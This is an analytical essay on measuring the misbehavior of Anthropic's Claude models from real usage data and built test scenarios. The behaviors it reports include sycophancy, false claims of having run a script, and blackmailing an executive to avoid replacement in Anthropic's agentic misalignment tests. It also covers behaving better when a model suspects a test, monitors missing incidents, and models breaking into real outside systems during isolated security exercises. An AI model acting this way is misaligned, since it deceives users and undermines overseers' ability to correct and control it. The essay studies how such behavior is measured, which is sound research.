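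Anthropic looked for reasons why Claude was so often sycophantic in conversations about relationships. Users pushed back in 21% of those conversations, compared with 15% on average elsewhere, and Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations with pushback but 9% of those without. At those rates, the extra pushback would raise sycophancy by about half a percentage point (0.06 × 9 ≈ 0.5), while the gap between relationships and the overall average is 16 points. Unless pushback has a much stronger effect in conversations about relationships, most of the gap must come from something else, perhaps the one-sided stories that Anthropic also mentions.

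### From failures to training data

Anthropic then used these findings to train two newer models, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos Preview. It identified the ways users push back before Claude gives in, such as criticizing its first assessment or supplying a lot of one-sided detail. It created fictional relationship scenarios based on these patterns and had Claude write two replies to each. A separate copy of Claude graded how well the replies followed Claude's constitution, Anthropic's document on how Claude should behave. The Clio team had described much the same method in 2024 for fixing needless refusals.

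To test the result, Anthropic used real conversations, shared by users as feedback, in which earlier models had been sycophantic. It gave the new model part of each conversation as if the earlier replies were its own, a technique called prefilling, and graded what the model wrote next. This is a hard test because models tend to stay consistent with what they have already said.

On relationship guidance, Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6. Both new models also improved on the other subjects, which suggests that they had learned something more general than how to give relationship guidance. In one conversation where a user asked whether their texts were clingy, Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its answer under pressure, whereas Opus 4.7 said that the texts were not clingy but that the user had described anxious thoughts throughout.

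Giving every model the same opening is fairer than comparing them on live traffic, where a new model may attract different users and questions. But a test built from old failures favors the newer model. Suppose two models are sycophantic equally often, but in different conversations. If the test contains only the older model's failures, the newer one will look less sycophantic even though it isn't. The size of this bias depends on how many of the failures came from Opus 4.6. The test would also miss any new kind of sycophancy in Opus 4.7.

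The halving was measured on a set of hard cases, so the 25% rate for relationships may not have halved in ordinary use. Anthropic could check by repeating the April measurement on Opus 4.7's traffic. Anthropic does not claim that the new training data caused the improvement, because many other things changed between the models. Claude was also the grader at every stage, so the problem of shared blind spots applies here too.

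### Traffic and constructed scenarios

Production traffic is best at revealing faults like sycophancy, which are visible in the text and frequent enough to count. Researchers could have used invented test questions to show that Claude flatters people, but not that it did so in a quarter of real conversations about relationships. Studying real conversations also avoids the problem that a model may recognize a test and behave better during it.

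The best argument for constructed scenarios is that they can test for conduct that is too rare or too dangerous to wait for. In June 2025, Anthropic published tests of what it calls "agentic misalignment", in which a model deliberately harms the organization it works for. Sixteen models from several developers played an email assistant at a fictional company. The assistant learned from the company's emails that an executive planned to replace it that afternoon and that he was having an affair. In the version where the company's plans also conflicted with the model's assigned goal, Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail the executive in 96 of 100 runs.

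The researchers could then change one thing at a time to isolate a cause, which studies of Claude conversations cannot do. When they removed the clash of goals, Opus 4 still resorted to blackmail 86% of the time. When they also removed the threat of replacement, no model did.

To close off alternatives to blackmail, the team also wrote emails implying that colleagues had already tried to change the executive's mind and that the rest of the board could not be reached. They revised the prompts repeatedly to make blackmail more likely. At the time, Anthropic knew of no such behavior in real deployments of any model.

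Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, considered this a serious weakness. Their paper, *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025), compares studies of "scheming" (a model covertly pursuing goals its developers don't want) with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language. The ape researchers collected impressive anecdotes, but when the psychologist Herbert Terrace counted the signs in recordings of his chimpanzee, Nim, he found that the trainers had been prompting them without realizing it. Summerfield and colleagues argue that the blackmail scenario likewise shows that models can scheme, but reveals little about how often they would in a less contrived setting.

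They accept that worst cases are worth knowing about, and they don't claim that scheming is impossible. Some of their other complaints, such as missing control conditions, apply poorly to the blackmail tests. On prevalence, though, they are right, and a little arithmetic shows why. The rate of a behavior in actual use is

P(behavior) = P(situation) × P(behavior | situation),

if it occurs only in that situation. The 96% is an estimate of the second factor, for one carefully built trap. If one session in ten million resembled the trap, blackmail would occur about once in ten million sessions, and a sample of a million would probably contain none. A clean result from traffic and an alarming one from the laboratory can both be correct.

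The second factor is also uncertain, because models may recognize that they are being tested. When Anthropic asked Opus 4 to first decide whether it was in a test, the model used blackmail in 55.1% of the runs in which it said the situation was real and in 6.5% of those in which it said it was being tested. Constructed scenarios may therefore understate the danger. However, Anthropic acknowledges that a model's stated belief is not always its real one.

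Clio does roughly the same kind of counting for Claude that Terrace did, and the traffic studies supply many of the prevalence figures people have asked for. But Anthropic's researchers cannot go back to the original conversations the way Terrace could replay his tapes.

#### Deception that leaves no trace

Claude's false assurance to Ines that it had run her script can be detected from the transcript, which contains no record of a run. Suppose instead that Claude notices a second error in the script, one that will undercount her orders every December, and doesn't tell her. The transcript would be identical if Claude had missed the error.

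A grader that sees only the text must treat the two cases alike, because they differ in what Claude knew, and a transcript may not contain that. It would flag the deceptive conversations as often as the innocent ones, and a larger sample would not help.

In a constructed scenario, researchers can control what the model has been told. Summerfield and colleagues describe one in which a model managing a stock portfolio receives an insider tip, trades on it, and then hides the reason from its manager. The model's report might look innocent on its own, but the researchers know about the tip because they planted it. Summerfield and colleagues point out that calling something deception still requires evidence that the model held an accurate view while giving a false one.

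### Looking for misbehavior in agents

To behave as models did in the blackmail tests, a model must be able to take actions, such as sending emails. Anthropic has used its tool to study such agents at work, but for other purposes. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) covered 998,481 tool calls, the individual actions that Claude takes inside customers' software. Claude rated each call for risk and autonomy from 1 to 10. Neither rating shows whether Claude did something its user hadn't wanted.

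One of the riskiest clusters involved hiding backdoors in software to steal access keys. These actions could have come from a criminal's request, a security test, or Claude acting on its own. Anthropic thinks many were evaluations, but it could see each action only in isolation and could not confirm this.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (June 2026) used about 400,000 whole sessions from its programming tool Claude Code. Claude graded who made the decisions, how expert the user seemed and whether the work succeeded. Success counted as "verified" only if there was also firm evidence, such as passing tests or saved code. This is stricter than the Economic Index, which relied on Claude's judgment alone. Sessions in which Claude claims success without such evidence would be a good place to look for false assurances, but the study was about the value of expertise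 and did not look for them. A user's explicit confirmation also counted as evidence, so a false claim could have counted as verified if Ines believed it and thanked Claude.

The system card for Mythos Preview, the safety report released with the model in April 2026, also drew on Clio. According to an online index of the card, Anthropic used the tool in its welfare assessment to find conversations that provoke positive or negative emotional reactions in Claude and to supply realistic tasks for a test of Claude's preferences. Both uses concern Claude's welfare rather than its misbehavior.

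Later in 2026, Anthropic searched about 481 million of its own test and training transcripts for misbehavior, using Claude to review the suspicious ones. It found four incidents in which its models had broken into real outside systems during security exercises that should have been cut off from the internet, and no others as serious. The method resembles Clio's, except that staff could read the transcripts Claude had flagged.

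Tests before release had not revealed misbehavior this severe. Anthropic also found that one of its newer monitors would have missed the worst incident, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat the targets as simulated. The company says that building tests that represent a model's behavior in deployment is an open research problem.

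## Outside tests and outside access, 2026

All of these studies came from Anthropic, in one case with outside co-authors. Researchers elsewhere were asking for usage data before Clio existed. In August 2024, the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), an American digital rights nonprofit, described a "use case information gap" in *Grounding AI Policy* (CDT, 2024). Many companies let researchers test their products for harmful uses but told them nothing about how people used those products. Policymakers therefore couldn't tell which harms were common enough to deserve their limited resources, or look into harms that nobody had thought of.

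Clio filled part of this gap four months later, but only Anthropic could run it, so outsiders had to take its statistics and privacy protections largely on trust.

### An attack on the privacy layers

Anthropic's 2024 privacy tests did not include anyone trying to extract information. *Cliopatra*, a March 2026 paper, tested this with synthetic medical chats and showed that private details could get through Clio's layers of protection and into the results.

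The patients were invented, so the paper does not show that Anthropic has exposed a real user. It does weaken the argument that several imperfect safeguards combine into a strong one. Four layers that each failed one time in ten would all fail together only once in 10,000 cases if their failures were independent. But three of Clio's four layers are language models following privacy instructions, so text that gets past one may well get past the others, and an attacker will look for such text.

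Damien Desfontaines, a specialist in data privacy who criticized Anthropic for not using a provably private method, compared Clio with Urania, a system from Google that does a similar job using differential privacy. A procedure M is ε-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ only in one person's data, and any set S of possible outputs,

P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · P(M(D′) ∈ S).

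With ε = 0.1, adding Ines's conversations to the sample could multiply the probability of any given result by at most 1.11, no matter how clever the attacker is or what they already know about her.

The guarantee requires adding random noise to the results. For a simple count to which each user contributes at most one conversation, the noise needs an average size of about 1/ε, or 10 in this example. That would hardly affect the disempowerment study's count of about 1,150 severe cases of reality distortion. It would obscure a count of five, but Clio's aggregation threshold would probably hide a count that small anyway. Anthropic could therefore add a guarantee to its main counts with little loss of accuracy, although publishing many counts from one sample would require more noise in each.

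Written descriptions are harder to protect. In Urania, a model writes them from privately selected keywords, without access to the conversations at that stage. Keywords may be enough to show that people want help with bakery scripts, but they seem much less suited to showing that Claude falsely said it had run a script.

### The AI Observatory and the work filter

Anthropic's statistics were also hard to check. In *We still don’t know how people are really using AI*, an August 2026 article for MIT Technology Review, Eileen Guo quoted the Stanford computer scientist Anka Reuel on the usage data that AI companies publish: "There is no independent source to corroborate it." Reuel leads the AI Observatory project with Shayne Longpre, a recent MIT graduate who argues that no single company's report tells the whole story. They and their colleagues combined seven existing datasets of conversations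 that users had consented to share. The combined dataset covers 85,633 turns (a prompt and its reply) in 24,521 conversations, from about 5,000 people using 52 models between 2023 and 2025.

The team then applied the Economic Index's work filter to these conversations and found that it would remove 48% of them. MINT Research's *Institutions and Political Economy* (2026), a digest of news and research, gives these figures for sensitive content:

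| Subject | Share of the removed conversations | Comparison figure | Estimated share of the subject lost to the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health and relationships | 44.2% | 31.2% | 57% |
| Harassment and hate | 27.5% | 5.66% | 82% |
| Sexual content | 16.7% | 2.4% | 87% |

MINT Research attributes the comparison figures to "Anthropic's analysis", which could mean Anthropic's own data. The figures more likely describe the Observatory conversations that passed the filter, since the Index is about occupational tasks and doesn't report rates of harassment. The last column assumes this second reading. For sexual content, the total would be 0.48 × 16.7 + 0.52 × 2.4 ≈ 9.3 percentage points, of which the filter would remove 0.48 × 16.7 ≈ 8.0, or 87%.

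This is a fairly weak criticism of the Index, because Anthropic built it to study work and said so at the start. Deep Ganguli, who leads the company's societal impacts team, described the filter in Axios' *Anthropic's "index" tracks AI economy* (2025). By January 2026, Anthropic was also sorting conversations into work, education and personal use, and only 46% of those on Claude.ai counted as work. Anthropic told Guo that its reports follow its research teams' specific questions.

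The finding is a better warning against using the Index as evidence about Claude's behavior. Anthropic's 2026 studies found the most sycophancy and the greatest disempowerment potential in personal conversations. A sample that leaves out most personal conversations would make Claude look better than it is.

We also can't infer from the 48% how much of Claude's traffic the filter removes. The seven datasets include WildChat, whose users talked to free chatbots that required no login. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026), a study of how people write fiction with chatbots, suggests that these users were more technical and more "online" than average. People with no account to lose may also ask for things they wouldn't ask for elsewhere, while people who knowingly donate their conversations may hold back the embarrassing ones. The Observatory also found that Anthropic's models attracted more coding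 than others did, so the filter would probably remove less of Claude's traffic. The coding result also gives some independent support to the Index, in which computing was the largest category.

#### What public data can check

Public conversations with Claude are scarce. *ShareChat* (2025), a collection of 142,808 conversations that users of several chatbots had shared publicly, contains only 946 with Claude. If severe reality distortion occurs in 1 in 1,300 conversations, as the disempowerment study estimated, we would expect 0.7 cases among them. Finding none or two would therefore be almost no evidence for or against the estimate.

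Much larger independent samples are possible. For Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt*, tens of thousands of Americans shared a year of their ChatGPT conversations, and the researchers analyzed 3.4 million of them. But the published analysis of conversation topics uses a language model that reads only the users' messages, so it can't detect misbehavior by ChatGPT, let alone Claude.

Surveys offer another check on the Economic Index. In *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) asked a nationally representative sample of American workers how they use AI in their jobs. They conclude that measures based on chat logs tend to put too many conversations into generic activities shared by many occupations. Their evidence doesn't depend on Claude's reading of a transcript, but workers are unlikely to report errors they never noticed.

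OpenAI takes a more promising approach to misbehavior, using recent production traffic to predict how often a new model will behave badly after release. Outside evaluators generally can't get such traffic, so OpenAI also tested the method with WildChat instead. Outsiders could try the same with Claude and read every reply themselves, but they would be measuring how Claude responds to WildChat's users, whose requests differ from those of Claude's users.

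### The pilot with Stanford, Oxford and METR

In August 2026, Anthropic announced in *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* that three outside groups had studied its usage data with Clio: the Social and Language Technologies Lab at Stanford, the Human Information Processing Lab at Oxford, and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. Anthropic believes these were the first public independent studies of an AI company's own data.

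Each group wrote its own questions and received results from about 250,000 conversations held in April and May 2026. Stanford and Oxford studied Claude.ai, and METR studied the programming tool Claude Code. The samples covered only consumer plans, so they again excluded businesses. For Claude Code, Anthropic included only users who had agreed to let it train on their data.

The contracts let Anthropic review the work on four grounds: users' privacy, information that could help people break its rules, its own confidential information, and accuracy. The groups were otherwise free to publish what they found, even if it embarrassed the company. These are good terms, and they gave the groups more independence from Anthropic than the disempowerment study's outside co-authors had, since those co-authors wrote their paper with Anthropic staff.

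#### Who controlled what

Anthropic still controlled most of the process. According to its *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026), Anthropic chose groups it already knew and trusted, helped them adapt their questions to the tool, ran and paid for the analysis, and reviewed every cluster before handing over the results. Its societal impacts team had the final say on what to share. Anthropic also requested corrections to how the groups described its methods.

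The team withheld or edited clusters that described how users had got around Claude's safeguards:

| Group | Clusters affected | Conversations affected |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford | 1.9% | 4.28% |
| Oxford | 3.33% | 3.85% |
| METR | 1.8% | 2.96% |

Anthropic told the groups which clusters it had changed and why. Some withholding is easy to defend, because publishing a working jailbreak would be foolish. But a successful jailbreak gets Claude to do something it was trained not to do, so the withheld clusters were among the most likely places to find failures of the model, even if users had provoked them. The Stanford paper, *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), also differs slightly from Anthropic on what was removed. It describes the material as conversations that broke Anthropic's usage policies, whereas Anthropic says it shared most of those.

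Anthropic also removed one of Oxford's facets because it strongly suspected that a badly phrased question had produced misleading clusters. The percentages for Oxford exclude this facet. Removing bad data is sensible, but only Anthropic could have read the conversations in those clusters, and under its own privacy rules it did not.

#### Questions tested on the wrong conversations

Anthropic's researchers normally refine a question over several weeks of runs on real traffic. The outside groups couldn't do this, because every new set of results would have needed another privacy review. They tested their questions on WildChat instead, where they could compare Claude's answers with the conversations. Anthropic found that some questions gave misleading categories on Claude's traffic even though they had worked well on WildChat, which contains more casual and creative use.

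Stanford's tests show how little checking was possible. For each facet, the team labeled ten WildChat conversations by hand and compared the labels with Claude Haiku 4.5's. The two sets of labels agreed 56% of the time at first. The researchers then rewrote the instructions until agreement on those same conversations reached 100%.

Ten correct answers out of ten would be weak evidence even on new conversations. A grader with a 26% error rate would get all ten right about 5% of the time (0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05). The team had already used these conversations to fix the instructions, so the true error rate could be even higher.

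The team's next test used 10,000 WildChat conversations, but it measured something other than accuracy. Shao and colleagues calculated how evenly each facet's answers were spread over its K categories, using the normalized entropy

H_norm = H / log K, where H = −Σ pₖ log pₖ

and pₖ is the share of conversations in category k. The result is 0 if every conversation gets the same label and 1 if all labels are equally common. The facet for how important a task was scored 0.75, so it did separate conversations into different groups. A grader that chose labels by rolling a die would score close to 1.

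#### What Stanford found

The Stanford group mainly studied how people work with Claude. In 72% of conversations, the user led and Claude assisted. Among conversations with a task that could be assessed, 56% involved work that was "consequential" or "high-stakes", meaning it affected other people, was hard to undo, or could do serious damage. In its announcement, Anthropic described this as over half of all Claude conversations. But 34% of conversations had no task that could be assessed, so the share of all conversations is about 37% (0.66 × 0.56).

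The group came closest to studying misbehavior when it looked at "friction", which it defines as anything that slows users down in reaching their goal. Friction appeared in 49.7% of conversations. The user alone caused 19.4% of these cases, usually by being unclear, and Claude alone caused 38.6%. In the remaining 42.0%, an unclear request and a misreading by Claude made each other worse.

Most of the friction Claude caused came from the limits of its abilities rather than misbehavior. Hallucination, where a model presents something false as fact, accounted for 8.3% of friction cases, or about 4% of all conversations (roughly 10,000 in the sample). This is the closest the pilot has come to measuring a rate of misbehavior.

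The rate probably misses many false statements, because the grader looked for friction first. If Ines runs her script again and complains that it still crashes, the grader may trace that friction to Claude's false assurance. If she believes Claude and leaves, there is no friction to trace. The figure is therefore more likely to include users who catch Claude's errors than users misled by them. The rate could also be too high, since nobody reports how often the grader flagged a hallucination where there was none.

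People often recovered well from these problems. When users corrected a factual error by Claude, the friction led to clarification, a better result or learning in 76.8% of cases, according to the grader. Shao and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't examine individual conversations because they had only clusters, so they couldn't check whether the corrected answer was true.

#### Oxford, METR and misbehavior

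In August, the Oxford and METR groups were still writing up their work, and Anthropic described only early results. The Oxford group compared users' feelings with Claude's behavior and found that users tended to be more positive when Claude was warm, and to push back when it refused or disagreed. The comparison doesn't establish which came first, or whether Claude was right to be warm or to disagree. Users' satisfaction is a poor test of whether Claude was right, because users had earlier rated disempowering conversations favorably.

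METR studied how much time Claude Code saves. Claude estimated how long each task would have taken without AI, and METR compared these estimates with how long the tasks took using different models. Newer models seemed to save considerably more time. METR also tested Claude's estimates against known completion times from an earlier study of developers and found that they were correlated. Studies of misbehavior also need to check the grader against facts from outside the transcript. The sample was chosen to span the release of a new model, so it could also have shown whether false claims of success became more or less common, but METR's question was about productivity.

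None of the three groups made misbehavior its main subject, though the contracts didn't prevent it. Anthropic's guidance to the groups shows that the tool was a bigger obstacle. Anthropic warns that the 2024 accuracy figures don't cover facets about the model's behavior. If a question requires Claude to name a problem in every conversation, Claude will find one, however small. The prompt that names clusters also slightly favors clear descriptions of harm, so ordinary agreement with a user may be labeled "uncritical sycophancy".

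Claude may also overlook its own faults, which is the opposite of this bias, but the two don't necessarily cancel out. A grader can exaggerate trivial flattery and still miss a false assurance in the same conversation. To estimate how common something is, Anthropic recommends fixed categories that include an option such as "nothing notable". Stanford's friction facet allowed for conversations without friction, which makes its figures more credible than those from a forced list of complaints would be.

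#### The privacy audit

Before publishing the three groups' data, Anthropic gave the clusters to privacy specialists at Imperial College London. They had two weeks and $1,000 in Claude credits to identify a user or otherwise break the protections. They identified nobody. They linked one cluster to a popular open-source project because the cluster's description repeated distinctive phrases from the software, but they couldn't connect it to any person or small group.

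This is reassuring about the published data, but it doesn't address *Cliopatra*. The auditors worked from finished clusters, and Anthropic likewise defined an attacker as an outsider who sees only what it publishes. Anthropic did consider whether someone could plant conversations to influence the results, and judged this possible but impractical because an attacker wouldn't know when the sampling would happen or what the researchers would ask. That argument is sensible for a study with an unannounced sampling window, but the auditors didn't test it.

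Anthropic plans to substantially raise the minimum number of users per cluster in later studies. This should make tools and people harder to identify, but will also hide more of the rare behavior that outside researchers might want to find.

#### METR's access in October

In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six METR staff members would have access similar to that of its own employees, and compared them to the examiners whom regulators station inside banks. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto their reports.

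In the pilot, METR submitted a set of questions and waited for a table of results. People working inside Anthropic can ask follow-up questions and find out which analyses the company ran but didn't publish. That kind of access addresses Reuel's objection more directly than another set of clusters would, although METR still depends on Anthropic to grant it. Employee-like access doesn't necessarily include reading users' conversations, since Anthropic's own researchers can't do that in a research run of Clio.
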